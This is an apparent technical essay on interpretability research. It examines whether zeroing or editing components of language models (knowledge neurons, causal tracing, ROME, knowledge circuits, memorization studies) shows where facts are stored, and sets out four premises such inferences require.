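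A current model shows much the same sensitivity. In *More Bits Won't Fix It*, Lee (2026) zeroed feed-forward outputs three layers at a time in the 48-layer Gemma 4 12B while the model located a marked liver lesion in CT images. The task requires reading positions from the prompt, not recalling a fact. Without zeroing, the loss was 0.653.

| Tokens | Layers zeroed | Change in loss | Answers that became less likely |
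|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 4–6 | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| Image | 10–12 | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
| Image | 19–21 | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| Image | 28–30 | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| Image | 40–42 | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |
| Text | 19–21 | +0.678 | 80 of 80 |

In Lee's test, which did not involve recall, zeroing early layers still did far more damage than zeroing middle ones. A researcher who had used only factual prompts could have read the same pattern as a map of stored knowledge. Early layers have more layers after them to disrupt, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because the damage rose again near the end. Token position mattered as much as depth. In layers 19 to 21, zeroing at text tokens did about 15 times as much damage as zeroing at image tokens, although the images took up most of the prompt. The text probably includes the positions where the model computes its answer. These results come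 from one task, on a model that had not been trained for it.

Early ablations aren't always harmful. In the layer-by-layer test by Vashistha and colleagues, ablating layer 2, 9 or 16 lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy, but ablating some other layers, including 5, 6 and 7, raised it. The test allowed only yes-or-no answers, so an ablation could raise accuracy just by correcting a bias toward one of them. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that any damage to an early layer ruins the processing in later ones.

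### Controls that separate the explanations

The two explanations predict the same loss for a factual prompt ablated at its subject. They differ when the same early layers are ablated elsewhere:

| Where the early ablation applies | If the layers supply the subject's attributes | If the ablation spoils later inputs in general |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's last token, answer from memory | Large loss | Large loss |
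| Other tokens of the same prompt | Small loss | Large loss |
| Subject's last token, answer stated in the prompt | Small loss | Large loss |
| A noun in a grammar test | Small loss | Large loss |

The second row needs care because the model also has to process the relation's words. A token that carries neither the subject nor the relation makes the test cleaner.

Geva and colleagues ran something close to this control when they gave later attention layers the vectors from early layers. Using early vectors for the non-subject tokens did less harm than using them for the subject, so the subject's vector needs more layers of processing. But the first layer was important for all tokens. When attention used the bare embeddings of the non-subject tokens, 5% of prompts had an extraction event, compared with 59% when it used their vectors after one layer. The evidence for enrichment is therefore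 much better for later layers than for the first layer.

The third row covers the experiments by Paraselli and colleagues, which put a false answer in the prompt. Ablating early layers at a picture's tokens mostly moved Gemma and Qwen toward that false answer, so the models could evidently still read the question and the false statement. This is evidence against a general breakdown. In Ministral 3 8B, the largest shift came from layers 9 to 14, so the important layers aren't at the same depth in every model. The shifts were clearest with windows of five or eight layers. With smaller windows, Gemma sometimes moved slightly toward the remembered answer instead.

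A third possible explanation for these results is that the ablation may stop the model from recognizing the Eiffel Tower, which would keep it from recalling facts about the tower wherever they are stored. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides evidence that recognition happens in early layers. It ranked the feed-forward neurons of a 28-layer model by how consistently they responded to each person or thing across different prompts, and for 99% of these entities, the top neuron was in the first six layers. Multiplying the activation of a layer-2 neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump only fell from 1.0 to 0.996.

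So early damage can be very specific. But this is a single case, and the intervention changes the residual stream four times as much as zeroing would, since it moves the activation from m to −3m instead of to 0. The neuron also seems to help identify Obama. If so, disabling it would block many facts about him without erasing them. Researchers could separate recognition from recall by testing whether the ablated model can match his name to a description in the prompt. If it can but fails to supply his birthplace, the intervention has disrupted recall but not recognition.

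### Adding early outputs instead of removing them

A test that adds information avoids much of the problem, because random damage should rarely produce a correct answer. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Too Late to Recall*, using three LLaVA models, which are language models later trained to read images. These models often recognized the subject of a picture but failed to recall a fact about it that the original language model could recall from the subject's name. For each model, the team took 100 questions where this happened, recorded the original model's early feed-forward outputs at the name, and inserted them into the image-reading model.

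Inserting the early outputs at the chosen positions restored 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% at random positions, so nearly half of the benefit didn't depend on the choice of position. The comparison also favors the chosen positions, because the researchers selected them by estimating where insertion would most promote the original model's answer. Still, the early outputs helped recall, and the recovery can't be a side effect of spoiling later inputs. These outputs may have supplied the attributes themselves or just an earlier, clearer signal of what the picture showed.

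### When early attention matters more

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran the largest repeat of the subject-token ablation and found that the pattern isn't universal. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, they tested 17 models on 100 facts each. They zeroed either the attention or the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and counted how many of the model's 50 most likely next tokens were related to the subject. This count again measures related words, not correct answers.

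| Model | Early layers whose removal did the most damage |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | Feed-forward |
| Llama 3.2 3B, most Qwen2.5 models | Attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | Feed-forward |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Both |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | Inconsistent |

The two Llama 3.2 models differ from each other, so model family alone doesn't explain the differences. The method also affects the result. In a test based on causal tracing, which restores parts of a corrupted run, cutting off the most important feed-forward layer of Qwen2.5 1.5B reduced the measured effect by 84%, while cutting off the most important attention layer reduced it by only 8%. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing result more, arguing that information can travel around a single blocked attention layer.

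Damaged inputs to the feed-forward layers could also explain the results behind the conclusion that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. The last token of a name gets information about the earlier tokens through attention. When early attention is zeroed at "nea", that position lacks the information that the name began with "Pietro", so the feed-forward layers above it can't add facts about the subject.

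## Does losing a fact show where it was stored?

As the example of Pietro Mennea shows, a loss alone doesn't locate a fact. To get from "zeroing the neurons in set S removed this fact" to "the model stored this fact in S", four premises have to hold:

1. Zeroing S removes the fact itself, not just one way of asking for it.
2. The loss is specific to that fact.
3. The loss doesn't come from giving later layers an unnatural input.
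4. S holds the content of the fact and doesn't merely route, scale or express content from elsewhere.

The first premise fails if the model no longer completes "The capital of Poland is" but still names Warsaw when the question is worded differently. The second fails for Ji and colleagues' 90 keystone units. Every benchmark score fell to 0 without them, but it is implausible that they store every fact. The third fails if zeroing a neuron that is always strongly active activates a later neuron that suppresses "Warsaw". The fourth fails for an attention head that copies "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland" to the end of the prompt, because the model loses the answer without that head even though the head only transports it.

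Paired prompts, matched random sets and other replacement values test the second and third premises fairly well. The fourth is harder to test, because zeroing the place where a fact is stored has the same effect on the output as zeroing the only route out of it.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues made the best-known case that single facts have addresses. They gave every feed-forward neuron in a 12-layer BERT a score for each factual prompt. Let P(a) be the probability of the right answer when one neuron's activation is a, and let m be its ordinary activation. The score adds up the slope of P as the activation rises from zero to m:

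score = m × ∫₀¹ P′(αm) dα = P(m) − P(0)

They approximated the integral in 20 steps. For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then kept only those that recurred across most wordings of the fact. They tuned this last threshold for each relation until the average fact had between two and five neurons, so the small number of neurons per fact is partly a result of the procedure. For comparison, they ran the same steps using each neuron's activation as its score.

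| | Chosen by score | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The selection method produces much of the gap between −29% and −1.5%, so the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The second half of the formula, which follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, shows that a neuron's score is the probability the answer loses when that one neuron is set to zero. Dai and colleagues therefore chose neurons for a large zeroing effect, then zeroed them and found a large effect. The comparison is still useful against the third premise. The neurons chosen by activation were far more active on average than those chosen by score,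 so zeroing four highly active neurons evidently isn't enough by itself to lower the answer's probability by 29%.

The low overlap between facts supports the second premise, as does a test on new text. Dai and colleagues collected web passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and hid the answer. The chosen neurons' activation averaged 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject and −0.018 on random ones. But this test can't show whether the fourth premise is true. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, at the position of the hidden word. A neuron there that promotes "Dublin" would be active whenever earlier layers had already computed Dublin as the answer, whether or not the neuron stored anything about Ireland.

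The first premise is harder to defend. A 29% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.57, so it would still be the model's most likely answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, cite an independent evaluation of attempts to replace facts by editing knowledge neurons. The highest success rate was 47.86%, in T5-XL, and the lowest was 1.66%, in GPT-J.

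Niu and colleagues found that the search worked just as well on grammar as on facts. They tested whether a noun takes "this" or "these". The search found the same BERT neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another neuron for 93% of nouns paired with "this". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" and "both" less probable, along with "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but more common with plural ones. Editing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The grammatical neurons were in the same top layers as the factual ones and about as concentrated.

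Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. A model could keep facts and grammar in the same kind of neuron, so finding grammar there doesn't show that facts are elsewhere. The experiment supports a narrower claim. If the search finds a few influential neurons for almost any word the model is about to produce, finding a few for "Dublin" is weak evidence that those neurons store a fact.

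Dai and colleagues called their suppression results a proof of concept and noted that more neurons would have to be suppressed for a relation whose neurons are more widely spread. That is a reasonable explanation for the small effect, but it also weakens the claim, since a larger set is more likely to include neurons that other facts depend on.

### Restoring an activation instead of removing it

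Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question from the other direction with a method called causal tracing. It uses three runs of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. An ordinary run, in which they record every internal vector.
2. A corrupted run, in which they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
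3. A second corrupted run, in which they put one recorded vector back in its place and leave the rest corrupted.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs is that vector's effect. Zeroing asks whether the model can do without a component. Restoring asks whether the component is enough to bring the answer back when the subject is otherwise unreadable. Suppose that the answer can depend on two components, A and B:

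| | Zero A in the ordinary run | Restore A in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| The answer needs both A and B | Lost | Not recovered |
| Either A or B is enough | Not lost | Recovered |
| The answer needs only A | Lost | Recovered |

Restoring can therefore find a component with a backup, which zeroing misses, but it overlooks one that works only with a partner.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

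These figures show where the model carries information about the answer, which may not be where the information came from. Restoring the subject's embeddings, for example, would undo the noise and recover the whole 18.6 points, even though an embedding only identifies a word. To address this, Meng and colleagues restored early vectors while fixing the later feed-forward outputs for the subject's last token at their corrupted values. The vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Fixing the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no such difference.

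The middle feed-forward layers thus seem to convert the subject's name into a form that later layers can turn into "Seattle". This is the best evidence for localization, and it agrees with the large losses that Geva and colleagues saw when they zeroed feed-forward layers at the same token. It points to a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, but not to specific neurons.

### Rewriting a fact

If a layer stores a fact, changing that layer's weights in the right way should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which rewrites one feed-forward layer so that the Space Needle is in Paris. They first average the layer's activations at the end of "Space Needle" over 50 random contexts, which gives a key k. Next they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" without disturbing its other predictions about the Space Needle. Finally, they change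 every write vector in the layer by a multiple of one vector Λ:

new vᵢ = vᵢ + cᵢΛ, with c = C⁻¹k

The matrix C records which activations tend to occur together on Wikipedia text and keeps the edit from interfering with other subjects. Λ is scaled so that the key produces the new output.

Meng and colleagues treat the whole layer as one memory and locate each fact by a pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for a few neurons per fact. In a test of question-answering edits on GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new answer to 88.1% of reworded questions after editing, compared with 21.3% before.

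Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where tracing places the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, already knew. Tracing placed many of them outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor usually edit, yet editing within that range still worked. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

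ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing didn't explain much more for editing methods whose success varied more, or for other kinds of edit. One of these edits aimed to erase the fact by making the right answer improbable, which is the closest match to an ablation study. Across all combinations of method and edit, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The main result also held when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing internal vectors instead of restoring them.

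In their view, tracing concerns where a model carries factual information, whereas editing concerns where one can best intervene to change what the model expresses. They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had similarly hypothesized that any middle feed-forward layer could hold any fact. If that is right, a successful edit at layer 6 shows that layer 6 can hold the new fact, but it is no evidence that the old one was there.

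Editing one statement of a fact also often leaves related statements unchanged. After Niu and colleagues used ROME to change Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Edits to such relations succeeded in over 96% of cases but carried over to the reversed statement in only 24% to 25%, or about 33% in LLaMA 2 7B. A change in someone's field of work, such as from philosophy to linguistics, carried over to the matching job title in 52% and 58% of cases.

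A defender of the storage claim can reply that a model may hold "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two separate associations, so editing one should leave the other intact. On this view, the model stores one-way associations rather than whole facts, and an ablation that removes one association removes only half of what people call the fact.

### Edits at random places

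Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, raise a more general objection. They studied truthfulness and attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 chat model, so their results bear on the reasoning about where information is stored, but not directly on facts in feed-forward layers. An established method had picked 16 of the model's 1,024 heads as the place where the model represents truth. Adding a fixed vector to those heads made answers more truthful, while the same procedure on random heads often had no noticeable effect, a statistically significant difference (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

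Next, they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as retraining all the attention layers, but so did edits at many random sets. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. For five of them, editing that head alone matched the full retraining, and the method used to pick the original 16 had not singled out any of these five. The random control had failed before because the earlier intervention suited the chosen heads better.

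*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), however, supports the defenders. It finds the neurons related to a fact and edits only those. When it substituted random neurons, edits succeeded less often and carried over less well to related questions, so the choice of neurons matters for that editing method. Wang and Veitch would ask whether the choice would still matter if the random neurons were given the best edit available.

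This objection applies less to zeroing because zeroing involves no training. An optimized edit can write new content into almost any component, while zeroing a neuron only removes its term from the layer's output. Researchers can still optimize which neurons they zero. BERT has about 77 quadrillion possible sets of four feed-forward neurons, and a search for sets that lower the probability of "Dublin" should find some that do so for incidental reasons. A fair control would be to run the same search for a different target, zero the neurons it finds, and measure the effect on "Dublin". It would also help to test on wordings not used in the search.

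### Storage or routing

A set of neurons can be necessary for "Warsaw" in several ways that don't amount to storing it. Each predicts other losses:

| What S does | What else should change when S is zeroed |
|---|---|
| Recognizes Poland | Poland's currency, language and neighbors |
| Turns countries into capitals | The capitals of other countries |
| Carries answers to the end of the prompt | Answers to many unrelated questions |
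| Raises or lowers the model's confidence | Probabilities everywhere, with few changes in rank |
| Holds the fact | Very little |

*Darkness Visible* argues that the supposed knowledge neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small are routing neurons. The paper applied Dai and colleagues' scoring to 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 neurons in that layer for each. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, though the lists for different facts, such as "Paris" and "Jupiter", should differ if these neurons stored individual facts. On average, 7.3 neurons in each list belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as controlling how the layer intervenes, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. The paper acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the excess, because the scoring favors influential neurons and these 27 are influential.

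Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, and fell on one. The proposed explanation is that these neurons promote common words such as "the", so removing them makes an answer already present in the residual stream more probable. In another of the paper's tests, the top neurons' activations were copied from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another. If those neurons held the first country's capital, copying their activations should have made that capital more probable. In each of five attempts, its probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points.

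The 8-point rise is odd because a neuron with a high positive score lowers the answer's probability when zeroed alone, so zeroing 20 of them together should lower it too. Either the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons interact strongly. This test also took a fixed 20 neurons from one layer, whereas in the original study Dai and colleagues searched all 12 layers of BERT and kept about four neurons that recurred across wordings. *Darkness Visible* leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts and treats its five transplants as illustrative.

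The paper also accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote the right attributes, as Geva and colleagues found. Earlier layers have usually assembled the answer by the time the model reaches its last layer. When the paper added up the last layer's output alone for 160 factual prompts, the right token reached the top ten for 18 of them, and for none of the 15 about capitals. The successes were heavily constrained phrases, such as "300,000 km per" followed by "second". This is good evidence that the last layer of one 2019 model doesn't store capitals, but almost no evidence about the layers that Meng and colleagues had in mind.

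In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traced the routes information takes through GPT-2 Medium. They zeroed the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers one by one and permanently removed those that made little difference. With fewer than 10% of the connections left, the right answer was still among the top ten tokens for 73% of the prompts used in the search, compared with 98% in the full model. The remaining circuits ran through attention and feed-forward layers at many depths and included "mover heads", which carry information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

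The circuits also worked on facts that weren't used to find them. For countries and their languages, the stripped-down model got 75% of new prompts right by this measure, compared with 16% for the full model. A circuit that helps with facts it wasn't selected for must consist largely of general machinery for that relation. Its connections are necessary for a given fact, but they can't be where that particular fact is stored. Yao and colleagues also tried random circuits of the same size, which scored 0, but this baseline is easy to beat because removing nine-tenths of a model's connections at random would make it fail at nearly any task.

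### When the storage site is known

None of these arguments can be checked against a known storage location. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created known locations by training sentences into chosen parts of a model. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data predated those sentences. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of a model's write vectors and trained only those until the model could recite the sentence. They then ran five localization methods on the model and counted how many of the altered neurons each one found.

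In a second test, Chang and colleagues used text that models had memorized during ordinary training, so its location in the model was unknown. They zeroed the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still produce. Both tests ranked the five methods in the same order, which gives some reason to trust ablation as a check on localization. The best method came from network pruning, and zeroing the 0.5% of neurons it selected in Pythia-6.9B made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the target text's tokens.

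But with every method, the model also got worse at recalling other memorized texts. The selected neurons mattered for those texts as well as the target, so the second premise failed even for the best methods available. The first test is also limited because it trains only a few scattered write vectors on one sentence, which forces the model to store the new information there. Ordinary training doesn't have this restriction.

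In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) show that the second premise can fail even when the storage site is known. They trained small models on children's stories, some of them repeated many times. In every feed-forward layer, they reserved some neurons and let the repeated stories update only those, while all other text updated the rest. Zeroing the reserved neurons to remove the memorized stories also made the model worse on new stories, and increasingly so as training went on. The other neurons had come to depend on the reserved neurons' output.

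General damage therefore doesn't settle whether S stores the fact. A loss specific to that fact is good evidence that it is localized in S.

Ghosal and colleagues then changed the training so that all text updated a shared group of neurons, while each repeated story also switched on its own small set. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, dropping those sets removed just over half of the advantage that repeated stories had over new ones, and general performance was no worse than with standard training. Training can therefore be designed to make storage partly local and removable.

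### Verbatim text and facts

Much of this evidence concerns passages that a model recites word for word. This takes dozens of correct tokens in a row, and one error breaks it. Many sentences can express the same fact, so a model could lose the exact wording of an article about Poland and still name the country's capital.

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) stopped language models from reciting memorized text by zeroing a small fraction of their weights. They studied Pythia models and counted a text as memorized if the model, given 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. For 64 such texts, they estimated how much each weight had helped the model learn them during training, then set the most helpful weights in the finished model to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing 0.002% of the eligible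 weights, at most about 20,000, was enough to stop it from reciting any of the 64. Its loss on comparable text that it had not memorized rose by less than 0.1.

The weights were chosen for all 64 texts together, so the result does not show where any individual text is stored. A further experiment suggests that the weights belong to a mechanism the texts share. Zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 texts intact, although it also raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. The head might help the model match the current passage to one in its training data. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more parameters.

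The strict definition also magnifies small damage. If an ablation left each token with a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of 32 right tokens in a row would be

0.9³² ≈ 0.03

so the model would lose 97% of its texts while still predicting nine tokens in ten. Eichin and colleagues met this fragility before they ablated anything. Between 10% and 20% of the texts that earlier work had listed as memorized failed the test on their own setup, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

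Their analysis of training found that, while the models memorized, the most helpful updates were in the input embeddings and the feed-forward layers. Yet most of the weights whose removal stopped recitation were in attention. Zeroing embedding weights harmed ordinary text as fast as it harmed recitation. The weights that change when a model learns a text may therefore differ from the weights it needs to recite that text, and "where it was stored" could mean either. The answer may also change if the model is trained further. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tested localization methods on models that then went through more training, and found that gradient-based methods were better at identifying in advance the components that would matter afterward.

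For facts, the nearest equivalent of a recitation test is to prompt the model with different wordings of the fact and with questions about its consequences. If an ablation stops the model from completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", it might have damaged only a familiar sequence of words. The evidence that the fact is lost is much stronger if the model also can't say which capital lies on the Vistula but can still read "Warsaw" from a prompt that contains it.

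### When nothing is lost

If zeroing S doesn't remove a fact, it is no safer to conclude that the fact isn't stored in S. The neurons in S may have been inactive on the prompt tested, or other components may have supplied the answer instead.

The inference can fail even without a backup, as edits made with ROME show. An edit stores the new fact in one layer by construction, but spreads it over all of that layer's write vectors. Suppose the edit gives "Paris" a lead of 6 logits over "Seattle". Zeroing a random 10% of the layer's neurons removes, on average, a tenth of what the edit added to the layer's output. If the lead shrinks in proportion, it is still 5.4, and the model still answers "Paris". Any other random 10% would give much the same result, so someone who tested the layer in ten parts could see the answer survive every test and wrongly conclude that the fact was stored elsewhere.

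A null result is stronger evidence if S is one or more entire layers and its terms were large on that prompt. Even then, it shows only that the model can produce the answer without S.

### What random ablation can contribute

A targeted ablation has to have a larger effect than a random one, which serves as the baseline. Neither of Dai and colleagues' sets was random, so their study lacks this baseline. Eichin and colleagues included random masks with the same number of weights as their targeted masks.

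Random masks also give indirect evidence of how concentrated recall is. If Dai and colleagues are right, a fact has about four neurons, and zeroing all of them lowers the answer's probability by 29%. A random 1% mask has a 1% chance of zeroing each of these neurons. If their effects add up, such masks would lower the probability by an average of 0.29% through these four neurons. If the measured drop were 10%, nearly all of it would have to come from other neurons, which either contribute to the fact or support more general processing that the answer requires. Testing the same masks on prompts that contain the answer would help distinguish these two possibilities.

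A random damage curve can't show where any single fact is stored, because it averages over masks and leaves out which neurons each mask zeroed. Researchers could record those neurons and look for ones that the most damaging masks have in common. The experiment would then become a search for specific neurons, and the same four premises would have to hold for any it found.
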